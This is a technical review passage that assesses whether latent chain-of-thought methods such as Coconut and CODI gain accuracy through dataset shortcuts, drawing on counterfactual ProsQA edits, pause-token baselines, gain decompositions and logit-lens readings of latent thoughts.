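The design strongly encouraged this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues say that the passages don't explicitly state the answer, but they only instructed GPT-4o not to connect it to the question. A 400-word description of something will normally name it. A model could therefore get every training example right by naming the subject of the passage and ignoring the question. In the MMLU experiment, by contrast, a quarter of the training examples contradicted the cue.

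The 13% without a passage may also overstate how much ability the model lost. Every training question came with a long passage, so a question on its own was unfamiliar input.

### The missing baselines

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut encourages shortcuts, citing a change in the model's errors when latent thoughts were introduced. After the first epoch, which uses only written reasoning, 20% of the errors consisted of naming the subject of a misleading passage. Latent thoughts enter in the second epoch, and from then on the share was nearly 100%.

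But in the second epoch, the model also sees the same data again and loses its first written step. A model that kept all its written steps might have learned the cue just as quickly, since two passes through thousands of examples could be enough to learn a rule that never fails. Testing this would require training a written-reasoning model and a no-CoT model on the same data for the same six epochs. Zhang and colleagues don't report results from either model for either planted cue.

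Their own control also suggests that Coconut training doesn't by itself make a model follow hints. The model trained on HotpotQA without passages went through the same curriculum, but misleading passages hardly affected it. Fewer than 10% of its errors were the planted answer.

The experiments therefore show that a model trained with Coconut can learn to rely on a planted cue, which is true of most training methods. They don't show that Coconut models learn cues more readily than models trained to reason in writing, or that Coconut's gains on ProsQA and GSM8K-Aug come from cues.

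*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) searched for input changes that would make models fail on GSM8K and other datasets, and found the text-based latent models more vulnerable than a written-reasoning baseline. Such a search looks for any input that breaks the model, so finding one doesn't imply that the model relies on a regularity in its training data.

### Changing one link in a ProsQA problem

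Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) provide the most direct evidence about ProsQA in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They trained models on the ordinary dataset, then changed one link in each test problem where this could make the other option correct, and checked each change with a search program. This produced 405 pairs of original and edited problems from the 500 test problems. In the other 95, no single change could reverse the answer because more than one route led to the correct option.

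In the problem about whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus, such an edit could make every terpus a boompus instead of a gerpus, so the chain from Eva ends at boompus. A model that follows the chain, whether in latent thoughts or in a single pass, should change its answer.

Jin and colleagues measured how often this happens when the model got the original problem right. If $A$ is the original answer, $B$ the new one, and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction, then their measure of responsiveness is

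$$\mathrm{CFR} = \Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A\big),$$

where $x$ is the original problem and $x'$ the edited one. On GPT-2, the written-reasoning model scored 0.725, Coconut 0.166, CODI 0.038 and the no-CoT baseline 0.003. Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original problems, but it usually gave the old answer after the edit. Guessing between the two options would have produced a score of about 0.5.

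On 345 problems that Jin and colleagues edited in both ways, accuracy late in training was 96.8% when the edit preserved the answer and 20.9% when it reversed the answer, so the edits did not simply confuse the models.

These results fit the definition of a shortcut much better than those of the removal tests do. The edited problems contain the same kinds of statements as the originals, yet accuracy on them is far below chance. A sound single-pass computation would have followed the changed link. So on most of these problems, Coconut's correct answers must depend on something that usually accompanies the right chain but remains when the chain changes.

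A low score is less informative for the no-CoT baseline, whose accuracy on ProsQA is only about 76% in other studies, because a model that guessed from an arbitrary habit would also keep its answer after the edit. Such a habit can't explain Coconut's accuracy of above 90%, so Coconut must have found a cue or combination of cues that predicts the answer very well.

Jin and colleagues also found that copying latent thoughts between the original and edited versions of a problem rarely changed the answer. Coconut apparently gets most of the information it relies on from the question.

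### Which cue could survive the edit?

Jin and colleagues don't identify the cue, but the way ProsQA's generator works suggests two candidates. One is the number of links into each option, which tends to be lower for the correct one. Redirecting the last link of the chain from the old answer to the new one lowers the old answer's count and raises the new answer's, so the old answer looks even better by this measure.

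The other candidate is the decoy, a named individual from whom the false option always descends. In the edited Eva problem, boompus still descends from the decoy, Tom, so a model that rejected the decoy's descendants would still answer "gerpus". The same applies to any edit that redirects a single link on the route from the individual the question asks about. The decoy's route to the false option can't depend on that link, because otherwise the individual in the question could also have reached the false option before the edit.

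Reliance on the decoy could explain why Coconut is highly accurate yet fails on edited problems. The decoy rule has no exceptions in the dataset, whereas the number of incoming links only tends to predict the answer and probably couldn't produce such high accuracy by itself.

Adding the statement that every storpus is a gerpus would test this. Both options would then descend from Tom, but the correct answer would still be gerpus. A model that follows Eva's chain would be unaffected, while one that relies on the decoy would lose its cue. No published study appears to have tried this.

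### When Coconut stops following the chain

Jin and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. Between epochs 11 and 20, when Coconut had two and then three latent thoughts, its accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Over the same period, its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, and its overall accuracy on the edited problems from 60.7% to 27.9%. Two more training runs with different random seeds showed the same drop when the three-thought stage began.

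The early figure is close to the written-reasoning model's 72.5%, so Coconut follows the chain about as well as that model while much of the solution is still in words. The drop comes at the training stage that removes the last written step from the shortest ProsQA problems, which take three steps. After that, training on these problems no longer rewards the model for following the chain.

Coconut's accuracy rises above that of written reasoning during the same period, so at least part of its advantage on ProsQA probably comes from the cue. The timing alone can't prove this, since a model might improve at several things at once. But it is hard to attribute the gain to better search when changes to the path the model should be searching affect its answers less and less.

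The pattern also appears in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where Coconut's responsiveness falls by 42.3 points over the same two stages. CODI has no stages and is unresponsive almost from the start. On GPT-2, its responsiveness score is zero after the first epoch and stays at or below 0.0065 through epoch 18.

### Longer chains in models trained from scratch

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* tests whether models can solve problems that take more steps than any in their training data. It trained five variants of a small transformer (four layers, 256 dimensions) from random initialisation, using the same 400,000 ProsQA-style problems of three to six steps and the same training budget for each. Only the written-reasoning variant was trained on the steps of a solution, and there was no curriculum. The study then tested the models on problems of seven to twelve steps.

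| Variant | Between question and answer | 3–6 steps | 7–12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Lowest accuracy, and sensitive to the random seed | Well below both latent variants |
| Written reasoning | The shortest proof, in words | High, but lower on longer problems | Lowest accuracy |
| Pause token | Six copies of one learned filler token | Slightly below the latent variants | Well below both latent variants |
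| Full-latent | Six latent thoughts | Nearly perfect | Slightly below bottleneck-latent |
| Bottleneck-latent | Six latent thoughts, the only input to the answer | Nearly perfect | Highest accuracy |

The full-latent variant has the same basic architecture as Coconut and can attend to the question as it writes its answer. The bottleneck variant can attend to the question while producing its latent thoughts, but must answer from those thoughts alone.

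The tests on shorter problems reused ProsQA's published graphs with different names and a new order of statements, so the latent variants' high scores there can't come from memorising particular names or positions.

The three strongest variants are almost equally accurate on familiar problems but differ on longer ones, so models with similar scores on ProsQA's standard test could also be solving it in different ways. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that GPT-2 with pause tokens and Coconut's curriculum scores 95.4% on that test, compared with 98.0% for Coconut itself.

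### The search algorithm in the bottleneck model

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* claims that the bottleneck model has learned to search forward through the graph. To test this, the study made pairs of problems by swapping the destinations of two links at the same depth, one on the correct chain and one on a matching wrong chain. The swap reverses the correct answer but leaves each category with the same number of links. For each pair, the study then copied one latent thought from the second problem into a run on the first, let the model recompute the later thoughts, and checked whether it gave the second problem's answer.

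If a model searches step by step, a difference between the two problems near the start of the chain should appear even in an early thought, while a difference further along should appear only in later thoughts. The bottleneck model showed this pattern clearly, the full-latent model less clearly, and the pause-token model not at all.

Next, the study looked for the parts of the network that carry out the search. The bottleneck model has 20 components (16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks). The study replaced them one at a time with their average output, as long as the reduced network still agreed with the full one on at least 90% of answers. The eight components that remained agreed with the full network on 90.9% of answers to new problems of seven to twelve steps. Agreement fell to 52.7% when the study disabled these eight and kept the others, and was 55.8% for random sets of eight.

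The study describes the search as a repeated lookup. A latent thought represents the categories reached so far. One attention head in the last layer compares this thought with the left side of each statement and retrieves the right side. If the thought contains "zumpus", for example, the head finds "every zumpus is a jompus" and returns "jompus". The last feed-forward block helps write the result into the next thought. Several heads then compare the thought with the two options.

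A thought can advance by more than one link, so six thoughts can handle twelve steps. The bottleneck model also keeps its accuracy with five or seven thoughts instead of six. The full-latent model's accuracy is sensitive to removing a thought, and the pause-token model's accuracy is sensitive to adding one.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to search in its latent thoughts without being shown the steps. They are weaker evidence about Coconut, because the clearest results come from the variant that, unlike Coconut, cannot look back at the question when it answers. The models are also much smaller than GPT-2 and were not pre-trained on text.

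### Length was not the only thing that changed

The longer problems also come from a different generator. Each contains two separate chains of equal length, and every additional link leads into a side branch, so both options have exactly one incoming link. The direct and pause-token variants, which rely heavily on differences in the number of incoming links, lose that cue at the same time as the chains get longer.

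Their poor results could come from either change. Since these variants follow the cue at every depth, its absence probably explains much of the drop. Testing all five variants on problems of three to six steps without the cue would show how much it explains.

The written-reasoning variant probably fails instead because it has to write proofs of seven to twelve statements after training on proofs of at most six. It does rely on a cue at the start of the chain, a first category with few incoming links and many outgoing ones. But that cue should still favor the correct branch in the new problems, because the additional links tend to make the wrong branches fit it less well.

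Longer problems are not harder in every way either, because every graph has 28 nodes and a longer chain leaves fewer for side branches. A seven-step problem has six side nodes per chain, and a twelve-step problem has only one.

Failure on long chains is not enough to show that a model uses a shortcut. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a different kind of recurrent model, a transformer that repeatedly runs the same layers, on graph problems of one to five links. With enough repetitions, it solved every problem of up to eight links, but its accuracy fell to chance at ten. Its success on problems longer than those in training suggests that it had learned a reusable procedure, although one with a sharp limit.

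*Linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, an informal project of about 20 hours, found another kind of limit in a two-layer Coconut model trained from scratch. On graphs with more branches than usual, the model's latent thoughts were closer to the wrong target than to the right one. The project did not check the model's answers, so this is weak evidence that the model would have answered incorrectly.

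### CODI on other arithmetic problems

Shen and colleagues trained CODI on GSM8K-Aug and tested it on three other collections of arithmetic word problems. SVAMP contains simple problems with variations meant to test robustness. GSM-Hard takes the GSM8K test problems and replaces their numbers with larger ones. MultiArith contains problems that take several steps. Accuracies are in percent:

| Base model | Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
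|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Written reasoning | 44.1 | 41.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 |
| | No-CoT | 19.1 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 41.1 |
| | CODI | 43.7 | 42.9 | 9.9 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written reasoning | 61.6 | 66.7 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| | No-CoT | 30.9 | 44.1 | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| | CODI | 55.6 | 61.1 | 12.8 | 96.1 |

CODI also beats the no-CoT baseline on all three. Its lead on SVAMP is 26.5 points with GPT-2 and 17.0 with Llama, compared with about 25 points on GSM8K for both models. A shortcut that worked only on GSM8K-Aug's story patterns would not transfer this well.

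CODI loses about as much accuracy on GSM-Hard as written reasoning and the no-CoT baseline do. On GPT-2, all three methods keep between 22% and 23% of their GSM8K accuracy, and on Llama they keep between 23% and 25%. Larger numbers are harder for these models whichever method they use, so CODI's low scores don't show that it memorised which numbers go with which problems.

Shen and colleagues point out that CODI beats written reasoning on all three collections with GPT-2, and suggest that it overfits less because it has no exact steps to imitate. The margins are only 0.1 to 2.1 points, and CODI's scores come from a single run. With Llama, written reasoning beats CODI on all three, so CODI's advantage may not be general.

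A model that transfers to other word problems may still rely on habits that work on word problems in general. For instance, the habit of subtracting both groups of employees would often give the right answer on other problems, and using larger numbers wouldn't reveal it. A better test would change the relation between the quantities, such as by making the two groups overlap, which would be the arithmetic counterpart of changing a link in ProsQA.

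Coconut is missing from Shen and colleagues' transfer results because its code was not yet public when they ran their experiments.

### Tests that are still missing

The fine-tuned versions of Coconut and CODI have been tested on fewer unfamiliar logic problems than the small models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that most ProsQA problems take only four or five steps. No published study appears to have tested the fine-tuned models on longer ProsQA chains, or on a version of the dataset in which both options have the same number of incoming links. The second test is more relevant to whether the models exploit shortcuts.

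In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to track a quantity through a sequence of changes and tested them on sequences of up to 100 changes. They used Coconut as a baseline on arithmetic and question answering, but reported no results for it on longer sequences. Their results also show that written reasoning can cope poorly with length. After training on sequences of up to ten coin flips, it scored 12.35% on longer ones, although the coin can only show heads or tails.

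It would also help to use a graph task that models can't partly solve by answering immediately. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a no-CoT model trained on gradually harder graph problems scored 49.0% on 5,000 new graphs, which is chance. The graphs may be harder than ProsQA's, but a high score on such a task would be harder to explain by cues in the question.

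## How much of the gain pause tokens reproduce

Coconut is trained differently from the no-CoT baseline, has six extra positions between the question and the answer, and feeds back a hidden state at each of those positions. Researchers can estimate what the feedback contributes by training a model with the same training method and extra positions, but with pause tokens in place of the latent thoughts.

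### What a pause token adds

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) proposed pause tokens in *Think before you speak* to let a language model do more computation before it answers. A pause token is a single extra vocabulary entry with its own learned embedding. The experimenter appends several copies to the question and ignores the model's output until the model has processed the last copy.

A question of $K$ tokens gives each layer $K$ vectors to work with, and $M$ pause tokens raise this to $K + M$. The pause tokens all enter the bottom of the stack as the same embedding, so the network can process them at the same time. Nothing that reaches the top of the stack goes back to the bottom. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore still the number of layers, $L$, whereas $M$ rounds of feedback lengthen it:

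$$\text{depth}_{\text{pause}} = L, \qquad \text{depth}_{\text{latent}} = (M + 1)\,L.$$

GPT-2 with six extra positions has a sequential depth of 12 layers with pause tokens and 84 with latent thoughts. The total arithmetic is about the same in both cases because, with caching, each position passes through the layers once.

The difference could matter in the problem about cutting grass. Its four equations are 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300, and each after the first uses the result of the one before. A model with pause tokens must fit all four into twelve layers, while a model with feedback could spread them over several passes. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the two multiplications don't depend on each other, so a model could work on them at two pause positions in parallel. Goyal and colleagues prove that for some tasks with more independent computations than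 the input has tokens, a two-layer transformer with enough parameters succeeds only if it has pause tokens.

Goyal and colleagues found that the benefit of pause tokens depended on whether they were introduced in pre-training or only in fine-tuning. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on nine tasks. With pause tokens in both stages, the model improved on eight tasks, although its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. With pause tokens in fine-tuning alone, the gains were smaller and less frequent, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. They conjecture that ordinary pre-training biases a model toward quick computation. Nearly all comparisons with Coconut start from a GPT-2 pre-trained without pause tokens, so they may underestimate how much pause tokens can help.

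### Six versions of the same model

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with pause tokens in two ways, both with as many pause tokens as Coconut has latent thoughts. Their plain pause-token model is trained only on questions and answers. Pause-as-thought follows Coconut's full curriculum, with pause tokens in place of latent thoughts. Comparing Coconut with pause-as-thought therefore isolates the effect of feedback, which a comparison with the plain model would mix with the effect of the curriculum.

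The first of the last two variants has latent thoughts but starts in the final stage of training, so its training includes no written steps. The second follows the curriculum but removes written steps without replacing them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the ± values presumably show the spread between training runs.

| Training data | Between question and answer | GSM8K-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
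|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Nothing (no-CoT) | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 1.0 |
| | Pause tokens | 16.4 ± 1.8 | 77.7 ± 21.0 | 75.9 ± 0.7 |
| | Latent thoughts | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | 76.1 ± 0.2 |
| Staged curriculum | Nothing | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 1.1 |
| | Pause tokens (pause-as-thought) | 24.1 ± 0.7 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.8 |
| | Latent thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.3 |

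Without the curriculum, neither pause tokens nor latent thoughts improve on the no-CoT baseline on any dataset, and both lower accuracy on ProntoQA. The plain pause-token model's spread of 21 points suggests that some runs learned the task while others stayed near chance. Latent thoughts without the curriculum never got far above chance.

### Splitting the gain

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the no-CoT baseline, $A_S$ that of the curriculum with nothing in the gap, $A_P$ that of pause-as-thought and $A_C$ that of Coconut. Coconut's gain then splits into three parts:

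$$A_C - A_0 = \underbrace{(A_S - A_0)}_{\text{curriculum}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A_S)}_{\text{extra positions}} + \underbrace{(A_C - A_P)}_{\text{feedback}}$$

| Part of the gain | GSM8K-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 21.6 − 16.5 = 5.1 | 99.9 − 93.8 = 6.1 | 95.5 − 76.7 = 18.8 |
| Extra positions | 24.1 − 21.6 = 2.5 | 100.0 − 99.9 = 0.1 | 96.6 − 95.5 = 1.1 |
| Feedback | 34.1 − 24.1 = 10.0 | 99.8 − 100.0 = −0.2 | 97.0 − 96.6 = 0.4 |
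| Total | 17.6 | 6.0 | 20.3 |

The curriculum accounts for 93% of the gain on ProsQA and all of it on ProntoQA. If the ± values are standard deviations of independent runs, feedback contributes 0.4 ± 0.9 points on ProsQA, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On arithmetic, feedback accounts for 57% of the gain, or 10.0 ± 1.7 points, which is much larger than the spread between runs. A cue that a single pass could pick up from the question is unlikely to explain this difference, because pause-as-thought trains on the same problems in the same order and could have learned the same cue. But the difference doesn't show that each latent thought holds one step of the solution, and researchers can decode intermediate results from pause-as-thought models too.

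The size of each part depends on the order in which we add the ingredients. If we start from the no-CoT baseline on arithmetic and add the positions first, then the feedback, then the curriculum, the three parts become 16.4 − 16.5 = −0.1, 14.4 − 16.4 = −2.0 and 34.1 − 14.4 = 19.7. Feedback adds ten points when the model already has the curriculum but lowers the score by two when it doesn't. The order barely matters on ProsQA, where the curriculum adds 18.8 points if it comes first and 20.9 if it comes last.

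### What the curriculum step contains

The curriculum makes two changes at once, supplying written solutions and gradually removing them. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* suggests that gradual training is not enough by itself, since its no-CoT model stayed at chance despite training on gradually harder graph problems. A latent-thought model trained at full difficulty from the start did no better, at 47.8%. Neither model saw written steps, so the steps themselves may be what helps on ProsQA, though the graphs in this study may simply be harder.

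The way the written reasoning is removed during training also matters, at least on arithmetic. Hao and colleagues report results for iCoT ("implicit chain of thought"), the earlier method they adapted their curriculum from. iCoT removes the written reasoning token by token instead of step by step, and the finished model answers immediately, with no extra positions. It scores 98.2% on ProsQA, slightly more than Coconut, and 99.8% on ProntoQA.

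On GSM8K, iCoT scores 30.0%, which is 8.4 points above Coconut's curriculum with nothing in place of the removed reasoning steps and 4.1 below Coconut itself. Hao and colleagues took the iCoT figure from the paper that introduced the method, so it doesn't come from a matched run. They suspect that iCoT's finer schedule and a few other tricks make training easier. A better schedule can therefore recover almost as many points on arithmetic as feedback does. The finer schedule might also help Coconut, which would preserve the advantage of feedback, but Hao and colleagues left that combination to future work.

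### Do the results repeat?

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* retrained pause-as-thought on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows 95% bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the test problems, so they reflect variation from the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs.

| Base model | Method | GSM8K-Aug | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pause-as-thought | 26.4 ± 2.4 | 95.4 ± 1.8 |
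| | Coconut | 35.7 ± 2.5 | 98.0 ± 1.3 |
| | Difference | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pause-as-thought | 26.8 ± 2.4 | 99.8 ± 0.3 |
| | Coconut | 33.2 ± 2.4 | 99.6 ± 0.5 |
| | Difference | 6.4 | −0.2 |

The arithmetic result on GPT-2 replicates closely, with feedback adding 9.3 points instead of 10.0. The intervals for the two models don't overlap. Removing the pause tokens at test time lowers accuracy from 26.4% to 21.4%, so the extra positions may contribute slightly more than the first set of figures indicated.

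On ProsQA, the 2.6-point gap comes from 23 errors by pause-as-thought and 10 by Coconut. Even if the two models never failed on the same problem, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so these two checkpoints probably differ. Coconut may not be better in general, though, because its score on GPT-2 varies by about as much from one research group to another, from 96.3% in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues to 99.0% in the one by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues. Separating a difference of this size from luck would take several training runs of each model. On Llama, the pause-token model solves one more problem than Coconut.

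Feedback still adds 6.4 points on arithmetic with Llama, but about half of that gain may only make up for accuracy lost to the curriculum. Pause-as-thought scored 26.8%, which appears to be worse than answering immediately, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe's no-CoT version of the same model scored 30.1%. The scores come from different groups, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, Coconut's small lead over no-CoT on larger models may understate how much feedback helps, if the curriculum suits those models badly.

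### What the weak baseline rules out

The no-CoT baseline trains on the same ProsQA questions and answers as Coconut, so it has the same chance to learn any regularity that connects them. But it reaches only about 77% accuracy, and the two other models without the curriculum do no better. So a regularity that GPT-2 can easily learn from questions and answers alone can't explain Coconut's 97%.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), which shares several authors with the Coconut paper, found the same accuracy limit in a much smaller model. A two-layer transformer trained from scratch on ProsQA was nearly perfect with Coconut, while the written-reasoning and no-CoT versions solved about 75% of the problems. Such different models could all stop near 75% because they rely on the same weak cue, such as the number of links into each option.

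This argument shows a limit on what a model can learn from the answers, but it doesn't rule out a regularity in ProsQA good enough for 97%. The false option always descends from the decoy individual, but to use this rule a model must follow links from an option back to that individual. Answers alone give a model little to learn that skill from, whereas a written solution names every category along the way.

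The curriculum could therefore teach a model to follow links, and the later stages, which score only the answer, could let it apply that skill to the decoy instead of the chain. This would reconcile the weak baseline with Jin and colleagues' finding that Coconut usually keeps its old answer when a link on the correct chain is redirected. This is a conjecture, but running the same edited problems on pause-as-thought and on the variant with nothing in the gap would help test it. If those models also kept their old answers, the cue would come from the curriculum rather than the latent thoughts.

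The ceiling also depends on the model. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's no-CoT experiment, Llama-3.2-1B reached 87.8% on ProsQA, eleven points above GPT-2, so the larger model learns more from the answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it infers better or relies on a better cue.

If the curriculum teaches sound inference instead, GPT-2 has enough layers to carry it out in one pass. *Reasoning by Superposition* describes how two layers can extend a search by one link. The first copies the names of the two categories in each statement to a single position, and the second looks up every link that leads out of the categories reached so far. The copying has to happen only once, so each further link takes only one more layer, and twelve layers are enough for the three to six links of a ProsQA problem. A two-layer model needs another pass for each further link, which feedback provides. This may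 be why latent thoughts seem necessary on this dataset in tiny models but not in GPT-2.

### Richer pause tokens and a single round of feedback

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, tested a stronger variant of the pause token. Their soft-embedding baseline gives each extra position its own learned vector instead of repeating one, and uses twelve positions where Coconut uses six. With GPT-2 trained on Coconut's staged curriculum, it scores 97.7% on ProsQA and 26.5% on GSM8K. For Coconut, they list the originally reported scores of 97.0% and 34.1%.

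With twice as many positions, each with its own vector, the gap on arithmetic is 7.6 points. The score is almost the same as that of pause-as-thought in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, so a shortage of positions doesn't seem to limit these models.

The same study includes a system with one round of feedback. A second network, the coprocessor, reads what the main model has computed about the question and produces all twelve latent vectors in a single pass. The main model then uses these vectors as inputs to answer the question. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained both networks together, the system scored 31.5% on GSM8K and 99.0% on ProsQA. One round of feedback recovers five of the 7.6 points, which suggests that much of what feedback adds on arithmetic doesn't require a long chain of latent steps. However, the system has about twice as many parameters as Coconut, which may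 account for some of the improvement. On the larger Qwen-3 model, it scores 38.6% on GSM8K, only 0.1 points above the soft-embedding baseline.

The curriculum is just as important here. Without it, the jointly trained system scores 11.2% on GSM8K instead of 31.5%. When the main model's weights are fixed and only the coprocessor is trained, the GPT-2 version scores between 52% and 55% on ProsQA, even with the curriculum. The main model's weights evidently have to change for the curriculum to have its effect, as one would expect if the main model does most of the computation on ProsQA.

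If Coconut used each round of feedback for another step of a calculation, more latent thoughts should help on problems with many steps. Hao and colleagues found that arithmetic accuracy rose steadily as they went from zero to one to two latent thoughts per written step. With three it fell slightly and varied more, apparently because adding three at once made the training loss jump. Amos and colleagues went further and found no trend:

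| Latent thoughts | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 32.65 | 33.48 | 31.29 | 32.35 | 32.65 |
| Speedup | 3.14× | 2.53× | 2.08× | 1.77× | 1.38× |

Most grade-school problems take only a few steps, so six thoughts may already be enough for them. The scores could also be flat because Coconut never learned to use the additional rounds. Either way, the gain from feedback on arithmetic doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

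### Unequal time

Pause-as-thought uses as many positions as Coconut but should take less time, because Coconut's passes must run one after another. Hao and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per ProsQA problem for Coconut and 0.08 for the no-CoT baseline. On arithmetic, Coconut took 0.09 seconds and no-CoT took 0.03. They give no time for pause tokens, but a model that processes them in parallel should be nearly as fast as no-CoT.

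On ProsQA, pause-as-thought reaches about the same accuracy as feedback in perhaps half the time, which makes feedback a poor use of time there. On arithmetic, an equal-time comparison would let the pause model be larger. It might have two or three times as many layers as GPT-2, and so more serial depth. None of these studies ran such a comparison, so the ten points measure what feedback adds to a network of fixed size, not whether it is the best use of the extra time.

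### A comparison on a larger model

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained several methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2. They used the same training data for each and tested on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
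| No-CoT | 11.3 | 28.4 |
| Pause tokens | 14.6 | 33.7 |
| iCoT | 24.8 | 60.4 |
| Coconut | 46.6 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 48.3 | 76.4 |
| Written reasoning | 80.6 | 88.6 |

Coconut leads pause tokens by 42.4 points on GSM8K and 32.0 on MATH-500, but these appear to be plain pause tokens without the curriculum, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. iCoT is a better comparison because it also trains on written solutions that are gradually removed. On GSM8K, iCoT gains 32.0 points over no-CoT (60.4 vs. 28.4), about two-thirds of Coconut's 47.7-point gain. On MATH-500, it gains 13.5 points (24.8 vs. 11.3), or 38% of Coconut's 35.3. The remaining 15.7 points on GSM8K and 21.8 on MATH-500 may come from extra positions, feedback and differences between the two schedules. They can't come from written steps, because Coconut's visible output averages only about ten tokens per problem.

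As with GPT-2, latent thoughts add something on mathematics beyond what gradual removal achieves, and they seem to add more on harder problems. The size of the gain is surprising, however, because Coconut barely beat no-CoT when Hao and colleagues tried it on Llama 3-8B. Their brief training and different data may explain part of the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues implemented all the baselines themselves to compare them with their own new method, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs. Training a pause-as-thought model on Qwen3-8B with the same schedule as their Coconut would show how much of the remaining gain depends on feedback.

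## What intermediate results inside latent thoughts do and do not show

On arithmetic, Coconut beats a pause-token model trained with the same curriculum by about ten points. If latent thoughts help because each one carries part of a calculation, researchers should be able to find those parts. A model that guessed 70 minutes for Carmen's puzzles from the wording of the question would not need to represent 30 and 40. Researchers have found such intermediate results for most correct answers, and they are the main evidence against the view that models solve arithmetic purely through shortcuts. On ProsQA, a similar method found a pattern that seemed to show a search, but later work found the same pattern in models without feedback.

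### Reading a latent thought as a list of words

The logit lens multiplies a hidden vector by the model's output matrix, as the model does when it writes a word, and lists the vocabulary entries with the highest scores. Dilgren and Wiegreffe keep the top ten. For the typical problem, these hold at least 90% of the probability in three of their four arithmetic models. With CODI on Llama, it takes 5,000 entries to reach the same share.

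For Coconut on GPT-2, the Carmen problem gives a clear picture:

| Position | Among the top ten tokens |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 | The marker that introduces the answer, 3, 10 |
| Thought 2 | 30 |
| Thought 3 | An end-of-text marker, a full stop, "whereas" |
| Thought 4 | The answer marker, 5, 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40 |
| Thought 6 | The answer marker, 30 |
| State after thought 6 | 70 |

The thoughts seem to hold the two numbers for the crosswords, then their product, then the same for the sudokus. The total appears before the model starts to write.

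The lens misses anything that doesn't correspond to a single token. Decimals and percentages often take several tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe represent each by its first non-zero integer, counting "5" as 0.5. The lens also misses information stored in directions that don't line up with any word.

### Searching backwards from the answer

With ten tokens at every position, a reader can easily see a solution that isn't there, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the check. They arrange the written solution as a tree, with 70 at the top, 30 and 40 below it, and 10, 3, 5 and 8 at the bottom. The search starts from 70 at the answer and looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. A solution counts as found only if every number appears before the result it leads to. A more lenient version doesn't require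 numbers stated in the question to appear in the thoughts.

They ran this search on the 1,194 test problems whose written solution ends in the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the search succeeded for GPT-2.

| Model's answer | What the search looked for | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The original solution, with all numbers in the thoughts | 54 | 5 |
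| Correct | Any known valid solution, with all numbers in the thoughts | 65 | 8 |
| Correct | Any known valid solution, with question numbers allowed | 93 | 71 |
| Correct | Best of five solutions to other problems, with question numbers allowed | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong | Any known valid solution, with question numbers allowed | 36 | 24 |

CODI's score depends on the lenient version because its thoughts contain intermediate results but rarely the numbers given in the question. In the problem about Terry's yogurts, the thoughts decode to 60 and 15 before the model answers 75. The written solution has the same two values, as the numbers of yogurts and packs. A model could also reach 75 by multiplying $2.50 a day by 30, without using 60 or 15.

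The solutions to other problems are a weak control. They have the same number of steps, but their starting numbers usually don't occur in the question, so the lenient rule helps the real solution far more than it helps them. A harder control would be a wrong solution that uses Carmen's own numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15 and 80 + 15 = 95. The comparison would then depend on how often the search finds the 80 and the 15.

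The gap between correct and wrong answers is also smaller than it looks. The search can start only if the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This is always true when the model answers correctly, but it is true for only 46.5% of Coconut's wrong answers and 49.9% of CODI's. If the reported shares refer to all wrong answers, the search succeeded for about 77% of Coconut's wrong answers where it could start, and about 48% of CODI's.

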